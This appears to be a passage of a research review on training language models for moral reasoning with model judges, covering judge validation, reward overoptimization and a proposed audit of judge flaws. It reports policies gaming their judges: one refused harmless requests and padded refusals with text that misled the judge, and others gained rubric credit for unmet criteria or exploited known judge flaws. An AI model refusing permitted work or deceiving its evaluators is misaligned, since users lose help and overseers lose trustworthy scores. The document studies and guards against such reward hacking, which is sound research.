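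The researchers wanted to exclude dilemmas with an easy compromise, because the policy could exploit the compromise for reward. But the solver checks only the translation into logic, as they acknowledge. If the extracting model encoded the landlord's two duties as "evict" and "do not evict", the solver would confirm a conflict, even though a payment plan might get the landlord his money and keep the child housed. The extraction prompt encourages this kind of encoding by suggesting a statement and its negation. The prompt's worked example, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, would fail the check. Its premise includes the fact that he stole the bread, so nothing he does can satisfy the duty not to steal.

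The researchers paired each dilemma with five frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which gave 780 prompts. In each prompt, they told the policy to resolve the dilemma strictly within the assigned framework and recommend a course of action.

### The self-judged tournament

The policy was Gemma-4 E4B, a smaller model that the researchers call 4B. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, each consisting of hidden thinking and a visible argument. The same model, with the same weights, then judged the answers. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders, which gave 56 verdicts per prompt and about 86,000 over 48 training steps of 32 prompts each.

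The judge considers 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections. It then names a winner for logic, for rhetoric, for dialectic (roughly, how well the argument helps settle the issue) and overall. Only the overall verdict affects the reward. If the judge prefers a different answer when the two answers are shown in reverse order, which the researchers call a presentation flip, the pair counts as a tie.

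A statistical model converts the 28 results into a strength, s, for each answer:

P(answer i beats answer j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1, which leaves room for ties. If it were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40 percent of the time and tie in the other 20 percent. An answer that was stronger by 1 would win 64 percent of the time, tie 16 percent and lose 20 percent. The program finds the strengths that best explain the results, with a pull towards a neutral value so that an undefeated answer doesn't get an infinite strength. It then calculates:

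reward = strength − 0.3 × (length − group's mean length) / group's standard deviation of length

advantage = reward − mean reward of the other seven answers

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that leaving an answer out of its own baseline only multiplies its distance from the group mean by a constant, here 8/7. The more important change from standard GRPO is that the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In groups of four, for example, rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.33, 0, 0 and +1.33, while rewards of 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1 give advantages a tenth as large. Standard GRPO would give both groups the same advantages.

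De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards because it favours prompts whose rewards vary little, citing *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). When answers are either right or wrong, GRPO gives a small improvement a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The weight is 2 when half the answers are correct and about 10 when 1 percent or 99 percent are. In a moral tournament, leaving out the division also limits the influence of judge noise, such as sensitivity to wording, when the judge can hardly tell the answers apart.

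However, the length penalty brings the same problem back. It divides by the standard deviation of the answers' lengths, so it is as strong when the answers differ by five words as when they differ by 500. If the judge tied all 28 pairs, the strengths would be equal and the advantages would come entirely from length. The keyword reward in MoralReason has the same effect when all the answers choose the same action.

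### How the judge compared with people

To validate the judge, the researchers used ratings from *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019). Ten crowdworkers rated each of 30,497 short arguments on 71 controversial topics, such as whether to ban payday loans. They said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. An argument's score is the share who said yes, with more weight given to more reliable raters. The raters often disagreed, with an average kappa of only 0.12.

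De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs of arguments, each pair on a single topic, and had the judge compare the two arguments in each pair in both orders. A pair counts as resolved if the judge picks the same argument both times.

| Judge | Human favourite, share of resolved pairs | Human favourite, share of all pairs | Other argument, share of all pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
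| 4B before training | 78.5% | 52.2% | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| 31B | 80.4% | 71.8% | 17.5% | 10.7% |

The two middle columns are derived from the published figures. The larger judge was only slightly more accurate on the pairs it resolved, but it resolved many more pairs.

Both judges did better when people's preferences were clearer. The 4B judge's accuracy on resolved pairs was 55.0 percent when the two human scores differed by at most 0.25, and 93.3 percent when they differed by more than 0.75. The weakness on close pairs is partly due to the human scores. In a study by Gretz and colleagues, people who compared such pairs directly preferred the higher-scoring argument only 66 percent of the time, even after the researchers had removed the pairs with the most disagreement.

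In a second check, on another set of arguments, the 31B judge agreed with each of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the 31B judge was not used in training, and the researchers report no such comparison for the 4B judge that produced the rewards.

Since the judge shares the policy's weights, training changed the judge too. On the 6,433 pairs that it resolved both before and after training, it picked the human favourite 82.4 percent of the time before and 82.2 percent after. But the share of pairs it left unresolved rose from 33.5 to 47.3 percent. The accuracy figures therefore leave out about 3,500 pairs that only the untrained judge resolved. The published figures imply that the untrained judge was right on about 71 percent of those, so the trained judge had lost useful information.

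### More "must", fewer concessions

To see how training on the reward changed the policy, the researchers compared its answers to the same prompts on the first and second pass through the training data. The use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, but by only 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for the answers' greater length. "Because", "although" and "even if" became rarer, sentences became shorter, and bullet points replaced numbered lists. An early answer about an execution contained the argument that a person has unconditional worth because she is a rational agent, while a later one contained the bare assertion that we must move beyond sentimentality.

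Within groups of eight answers, the reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers measured. Half of the features that changed consistently in all three training runs were clearly associated with the reward, and 82 percent of those changed in the direction the reward favoured. The policy also used "can", "may" and "might" more often, except under Kantian prompts, so the researchers call the new style decisive rather than dogmatic.

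Training with the judge didn't lead the policy to add philosophical terms to its answers. Under Kantian prompts, Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. A researcher who checked for reward hacking only by looking for answers that name Kant and Mill would have missed the change in tone.

The visible answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compares each answer's length with the others in its group of eight, so it has no effect if all of them grow together.

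### What improved and what did not

The researchers tested the policy on three benchmarks that it hadn't trained on:

- For MoralChoice, they reversed the order of the two actions in Scherrer and colleagues' 680 ambiguous dilemmas and counted how often the policy's verdict changed.
- Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measure how far models flatter people who ask for advice. Moral sycophancy is the share of conflicts in which a model tells each side, in separate conversations, that it isn't at fault. Framing acceptance is the share of replies that adopt the person's assumptions without questioning them.
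- Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, ask models to pick the original moral of a fable from five options.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, either chosen at random or selected to show the desired behavior.

| | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips under reordering | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
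| Vague advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

The fall in flips is a real improvement, because the order of the options doesn't affect which action is right. The trained policy also recognised ambiguity slightly more often than before (19.1 percent, up from 16.0), so the improvement didn't come from ignoring the difficulty of the dilemmas. But Scherrer and colleagues also used three question formats, and a verdict that stays the same when the options are reordered may still change with the format.

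A policy that recommended eviction in every case would never flip, even when its advice was bad. *MORABLES* contains an example of consistency without accuracy. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced the correct moral with "none of the other options". When a model chose a wrong moral instead, they checked whether it had also called that moral true in a separate question. Mistral 7B, the least accurate model on the main test at 28.4 percent, was consistent 99.3 percent of the time because it called nearly every moral true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate at 84.8 percent, was consistent only 62.3 percent of the time.

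Consistency also depended on the policy's role. The training that halved its flip rate on moral dilemmas raised the rate from 29.9 to 38.5 percent when the policy compared other people's arguments.

Each of the three measures that failed to improve has weaknesses. For the sycophancy test, GPT-4o took stories in which the crowd had found one side not at fault and rewrote them from the other side's point of view. A model that tells both sides they are not at fault therefore contradicts the crowd at least once. But a model that blamed everyone would score a perfect zero, so a low score wouldn't prove good judgment. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student audit by Wang from early 2026, also found that 52 percent of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful ones lowered the measured sycophancy by 13 percentage points. A flaw like this affects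 a model's score more than the comparison between two versions of the model, so the lack of improvement is still informative.

The framing result relies on unvalidated judges. Cheng and colleagues scored replies with GPT-4o and checked its scores against expert labels, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had each model score its own replies. Framing acceptance rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent under self-scoring, and from 54.3 to 58.6 percent when the 31B model scored the same replies. Both judges' scores show a rise, but there is almost no agreement between them on which replies accepted the framing (kappa below 0.1). The researchers therefore interpret only the direction of the change.

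The fable test needs no judge, and the fall of 3.1 points is larger than the margin of error. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call it their only benchmark with unambiguous right answers. But identifying the moral Aesop intended is partly a test of reading. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf refuses to pay, saying that she should be glad to have kept her head. The correct answer is that one should expect no reward for serving the wicked. A reader can identify that moral without accepting it, and a model may remember it from its training data. The fall could therefore reflect poorer comprehension or recall instead of poorer moral judgment, but it still doesn't support the idea that practice in arguing improves judgment.

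### Two variations and four examples

The researchers repeated the training twice, changing one thing each time. The main run trained the model only on its visible answers, not on its hidden thinking. One variation trained it on both, and the other replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones that a model had invented.

The run with training on the thinking and the run with invented dilemmas both had verdict flips within about a point of the main run, but they were more sycophantic, by 3.7 and 4.6 points respectively. Training on the thinking recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on fables, but it raised framing acceptance by another 5.8 points. The invented dilemmas reproduced most of the change in style at nearly full strength, so the "must" and "should" came from the reward and not from nineteenth-century prose.

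Ignoring the thinking had the side effect of shortening it from 392 to 265 words while the answers grew longer, and the thinking and answers had fewer words in common. This makes the visible argument less certain evidence of the policy's real reasons, though it doesn't prove that the two had diverged.

The four worked examples, even when chosen at random, reduced flips more than training with the 86,000 verdicts did. This suggests that the untrained model could already give stable answers and needed only a prompt to commit to an answer. The comparison somewhat favours the examples, because they came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. But of 587 dilemmas with an obvious answer, the model called 32 irresolvable with the selected examples and 103 with the random ones, compared with 5 before training and 3 after.

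The selected examples also reduced moral sycophancy from 45.3 to 26.8 percent, so the 4B model could do better on this measure, but the tournament never rewarded it for doing so.

### Why validation gave no protection

The validation tested whether the judge recognises good arguments, but the researchers wanted sound moral judgments. Gretz and colleagues had told their raters to ignore their own opinions, so a judge that matches them should give high scores to good arguments both for and against eviction. None of the 15 aspects in the judge's instructions asks whether the recommended action is right, and the prompts assigned each answer its ethical framework. The link between arguing well and judging well was a hypothesis that the judge's agreement with people about arguments couldn't test.

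The training also gave the policy little practice in questioning a premise. Every prompt presented a summary of a novel's plot as fact and asked for a verdict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for verdicts learns to reach them in the easiest way, by accepting what the prompt says. That would explain why it became firmer and more accepting at the same time. The worked examples fit this account, since they made the model more direct and much more willing to accept the user's framing.

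The arguments used in validation were also much shorter than those in training. The crowdworkers' arguments had at most 210 characters, or about 35 words, while the policy's averaged 780 words even at the start of training. Validation on such short texts can't test how a judge reacts to an extra 300 words or to a confident tone throughout an essay. The judge did favour longer answers from the policy before the penalty cancelled this preference within each group.

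The aspect that best tracked the judge's overall verdict also changed with the material. On the crowdworkers' arguments, the 4B judge's overall verdict matched its verdict on rhetoric most often, which made the researchers worry that it would reward persuasive style. On the policy's answers, the overall reward followed dialectic most closely (a rank correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68), and rhetoric least (0.53). This is reassuring about rhetoric, but it means that the validation misidentified the aspect the reward would follow most closely. Nobody asked people to rate the policy's own arguments.

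As with the MoReBench judge, the answers compared in training are probably closer in quality than those used for validation. If so, many training comparisons resemble the close pairs, on which the 4B judge was right only 55 percent of the time. A slight but consistent bias toward "must" could then decide more verdicts than differences in reasoning do.

### Could size, short training or self-judging explain it?

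The policy is small, and the researchers acknowledge that they trained only one size. A larger model might gain more from practice in arguing. Size clearly matters on fables, where models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 28 and 47 percent in Marcuzzo and colleagues' tests and the best large models of the time scored about 85 percent. But Cheng and colleagues found no consistent link between size and sycophancy within the Llama and Mistral families. A larger judge alone probably wouldn't have changed the outcome much, because the 31B judge resolved more pairs but had nearly the same accuracy on them.

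Training made only two passes through 156 dilemmas, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues don't discuss whether this explains why the policy's moral judgment didn't improve. It was long enough to change the policy's style and halve its flips. A longer run might have improved its judgment, or it might have increased framing acceptance further. The researchers haven't tracked whether framing acceptance rises as the policy becomes more decisive, which would help decide between these possibilities. They also trained each version only once, so their margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

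Self-judging is harder to rule out. A model may prefer text that resembles its own, and here the judge changed with every update to the policy. The researchers say they can't tell whether the new style comes from self-judging or from rewarding argument quality in general, because they never trained against a fixed judge. Training with the unchanged 31B model as the judge would separate the two explanations.

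The study also lacks a control like Singh's random reward. If the program had picked the winners at random, the policy would still have practised making recommendations in the same format. Since four random examples reduced flips to 4.3 percent, some of the gain in consistency might have appeared without a judge.

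## What happens to tested judges once a policy trains against them

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their judge on short arguments by crowdworkers, then used it to score a policy's essays. Even a test on the policy's own essays would have gone out of date, because training on the judge's scores changes the policy. The policy writes more of whatever the judge overrates, including kinds of answer that were too rare to affect the test result.

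Suppose a researcher tests a judge on 10,000 answers to the landlord. Five of them end with a long list of philosophers, and the judge wrongly gives all five the top score. If it makes no other mistakes, it is right 99.95 percent of the time. But a policy that occasionally writes such lists gets the top score whenever it does, so training makes the lists more common, and once every bad answer ends with one, the same judge is wrong about all of them.

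Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward has a low average error on the test data but the policy that maximises it is bad. They prove that a low enough error rules this out, but the error their bound permits is proportional to the rarest answer's share of the data. Almost any particular piece of free text is extremely rare, so no judge could meet the bound in practice. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point doesn't remove the problem. Lukas Fluri writes in *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, a summary of the paper, that this is a worst-case analysis. It shows that training against a judge with a good test result can produce a bad policy, but not how often this happens with real judges.

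Measuring how training affects a judge's accuracy requires a known ground truth, and collecting human verdicts throughout a training run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score. That score rose at first and then fell. Independent, normally distributed noise in the smaller models couldn't have caused the fall, because it would only make true quality rise more slowly than the reward. The fall therefore suggests that the policy had found a systematic error in the smaller model.

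### Judges that reason and judges that don't

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language-model judges. The study, from Meta and Yale, used general instructions rather than moral questions. It used GPT-oss-120b, which is also MoReBench's usual judge, as a stand-in for the ground truth. This reference judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to copy its scores.

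Some of these small judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO to bring their scores closer to the reference judge's. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 other examples, using Krippendorff's alpha scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement. They then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, while the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

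| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' results with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the reference judge | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitating medium-length reasoning | 85.99 | In between |
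| 4B, imitating full reasoning | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, imitating full reasoning | 89.34 | High scores |

Nearly all the policies got close to the maximum score from the judge they trained on. When that judge didn't reason, the reference judge's score fell as the training judge's score rose. A larger judge delayed the fall. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried.

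Agreement on fixed answers didn't predict these outcomes. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet only the 4B judge's policies did well. Three judges in the table with an agreement of about 86 led, between them, to all three outcomes.

These results don't by themselves justify using a judge that imitates a stronger judge's reasoning, because at least one policy scored well by misleading the reference judge. The policies' scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, and Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama 3.1 8B policy to find out why. The policy was consistently refusing harmless requests and surrounding the refusals with text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of the answer. The reference judge gave such answers high scores, although it had already been instructed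 to mark down answers written to manipulate it. Rewriting the instructions to target this behavior didn't help.

The deception also worked on another judge with a different task. On Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4). A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. The policies trained from Qwen models scored much lower. All these judges are old by now, and a current one might detect the deception.

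Liu and colleagues conclude that training a small judge on the reference judge's reasoning makes it more effective. Another possible explanation is that the small judge also learns the reference judge's errors. Both judges would then overrate the same answers, and both scores would rise as the policy learned to produce them. The other small judges may make different errors, so the reference judge's score falls when a policy exploits them. If so, the reference judge's score depends on which errors the two judges share as well as on the quality of the answers.

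A second judge is therefore useful for detecting problems but not as the final check. If its score falls while the reward rises, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to fool both judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge in this limited way. A stronger judge from another model family grades the policy every 20 steps, but the paper warns that this judge "is not ground truth".

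The same caution applies to regrading Zhang and colleagues' policies with GPT-oss-120b. Even after a good result, people would still have to read the answers. In Liu and colleagues' study, reading 100 was enough because refusals are easy to tell from essays. A gradual shift towards "must" or stock compromises is much harder to notice, so people would have to compare answers from before and after training without knowing which are which.

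### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways a rubric reward can fail. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can omit something important. Their questions are medical and scientific, not moral, but the answers are open-ended and the judge checks them against weighted criteria, as in MoReBench.

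The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but had no influence on training. The panel members' verdicts on single criteria agreed with those of human graders at a macro-F1 of 79 to 81, about as high as the agreement between humans on similar benchmarks.

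Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to count as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members judge unmet.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% in medicine, 75.8% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
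| GPT-oss-120b | 92.1% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Measured against the panel, GPT-4o-mini judged about five in six criteria correctly on the starting policy's medical answers. By the end of training, about two thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong. Training had concentrated the policy's gains where the judge made mistakes. The stronger judge greatly reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

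The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, and the mix was nearly the same for both judges. The judge passed answers that met only some parts of a criterion, credited points that the answer never made explicitly, or accepted a related but different point. All three mistakes could occur with a moral criterion such as "weighs the child's illness against the landlord's mortgage". An answer might mention only the illness, list both facts without weighing them, or discuss family hardship in general.

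Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, around the time the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97 in absolute value). A researcher without human raters could use the gap to decide when to stop training on moral rubrics.

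But the gap only indicates whether the policy is still learning to follow the rubric. To test whether following it improved the answers, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-oss-120b. The panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

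A likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6 percent depended on correctness or on avoiding something. MoReBench has a similar imbalance. In its Himalayan dilemma, 45 of the 51 points, or 88 percent, are for including something. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the two listed faults more influence than their share of the points, but no formula can penalise faults that the rubric doesn't list.

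Adding up points also lets a policy miss a critical criterion and recover the points from easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a route to reward hacking. In the landlord's rubric, considering the child's health is worth 3 points. An answer that ignores the child can make up those 3 points by considering the landlord's finances and proposing a concrete step.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with people only on single criteria, not on which answer was better overall, so people might value completeness more than the panel did when it had no rubric. Each set-up had only one training run. Even so, the same three models reversed their preference depending on whether they used the rubric, so a better judge wouldn't have fixed the reward.

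### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

If a judge has several flaws, it would help to know before training which one matters most. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a way to predict this for judges of mathematics answers. A policy can only learn to exploit a flaw if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it and the judge sometimes accepts that answer. They therefore multiply the two rates:

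exposure = share of the policy's answers that have the flaw × share of such answers that the judge wrongly accepts

The expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step is the share of answers containing a flaw, times the rate at which the judge accepts that flaw, times the number of answers per step. In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy first exploited a flaw that appeared in 2.13 percent of the starting policy's answers and that the judge accepted 61 percent of the time, which gives about 3.3 rewarded answers per step. The judge accepted a second flaw 90 percent of the time, but the starting policy produced it in only 0.59 percent of answers, which gives about 1.4.

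Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known kinds of flaw, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy. The model produced these flaws so rarely (19 in 174,760 answers) that the researchers had to teach it to produce them. They fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some with flawed ones. Each flaw made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that a flaw could be common in one starting policy and rare in another. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with a judge as the only reward, while a program checked the answers against the known solutions.

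Across 36 runs with seven judges, the policy exploited a flaw in 12. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw it exploited first in all 12, while the judge's rate of wrongly accepting flaws was correct in six and the policy's rate of producing them in two. The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they aren't fully independent. But in six further runs with new starting policies, Lyu and colleagues taught just two flaws, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the two rates, and exposure was right every time.

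They also used the AUROC to compare how well different measures separate exploited flaws from unexploited ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited flaw has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| Measure of risk | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| Judge's rate of wrong acceptance | 0.937 |
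| Policy's rate of producing the flaw | 0.847 |
| Low accuracy of the judge on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

A value below 0.5 means that exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate judges. This comparison puts accuracy at some disadvantage as a predictor, because each judge has a single accuracy figure, which can't distinguish between its flaws. It also covers only four judges, too few to conclude that accuracy increases the risk. But accuracy clearly gave no protection. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was made from was 93.3 percent accurate, and the policy exploited it in one run out of three.

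Lyu and colleagues had measured judge accuracy on the policy's own answers, which is usually better than using other models' answers. The test failed here because the sample contained almost no flawed answers.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The vulnerable judges at first accepted about 20 percent of answers to hard problems and about 64 percent of answers to easy ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a trick that works gets a larger advantage when few honest attempts succeed. An accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones.

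Fixing one flaw didn't help for long. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a program that rejected the flaw the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different flaw instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than it had the original. Exposure also predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a second flaw, and in each case the judge accepted that flaw more often than the first.

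### A proposal for auditing a moral judge

Researchers could run a similar audit on a moral judge before training. The procedure proposed below is untested and does not come from any of these studies.

The candidate flaws would be features that a judge might reward for their own sake, such as length, hedging or the names of ethical theories. A researcher would first have the starting policy answer each of a few hundred dilemmas several times, then count how often each feature appears. These features are probably already common, unlike the mathematical flaws, so the researcher would not need to teach them to the policy.

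Next, the researcher would take some of these answers and write a second version of each, adding or removing one feature but keeping the arguments and the recommendation. People would confirm that the two versions have equal moral content. The judge would score both with the instruction it uses in training, and the average difference in score would be the feature's gain.

A moral judge gives graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting answers, so the formula has to change. Lyu and colleagues also tested a refined score, which multiplies a flaw's frequency by the average advantage of answers that have it. It separated exploited from unexploited flaws even better than exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.993. For a feature that appears in a share p of answers, the equivalent is

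push = p × (1 − p) × gain / standard deviation of scores within a group

The factor 1 − p is there because GRPO compares answers with each other. If nearly every answer hedges, hedging gives almost none of them an advantage. For rare flaws, like those in mathematics, the factor is close to 1. These invented figures assume a standard deviation of 0.8:

| Feature | Share of answers | Gain in score | Push |
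|---|---|---|---|
| Names an ethical theory | 30% | 0.4 | 0.105 |
| Longer than 600 words | 50% | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| Hedges its conclusion | 95% | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Praises its own balance | 1% | 1.0 | 0.012 |

The formula predicts that the names of theories will spread first, even though self-praise has the largest gain. Self-praise could take over later if the policy keeps producing it. The researcher should record this prediction before training and then track how common each feature becomes.

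A feature can also spread because it tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave answers a bonus for a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Their tasks were following instructions and answering health questions, not moral reasoning. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started earlier when the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones at the start of training.

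The researcher should therefore also compare the scores of ordinary answers with and without each feature. That difference better predicts which features will spread, while the paired versions show how much of the difference the feature itself causes.

The biggest obstacle is that moral answers have no answer key. In mathematics, a program can show that the judge has accepted a wrong answer. But hedging may improve an answer to a hard dilemma, so a higher score for the hedged version isn't necessarily an error. Similarly, naming a theory can make an argument clearer, and a longer answer may explain its reasons better. Unless people judge whether the paired versions are equally good, the audit can show what the judge rewards but not whether it is wrong to reward it.

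The numbers from mathematics don't carry over to moral reasoning either. In the main runs, no flaw took hold with an exposure below about 1.9 rewarded answers per step, but that threshold comes from one small policy trained for 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues' flaws also replaced the whole answer, so they competed with each other and usually only one spread. A moral answer can have several flaws at once, such as excessive length, hedging and name-dropping of philosophers, and still contain a good argument.

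An audit also covers only the features on the researcher's list, and this list doesn't include the "must" and "should" that spread in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' policy. Comparing the wording of high- and low-scoring answers from the starting policy might have added those words. It probably wouldn't have revealed the strategy of Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, which emerged only after hundreds of training steps.
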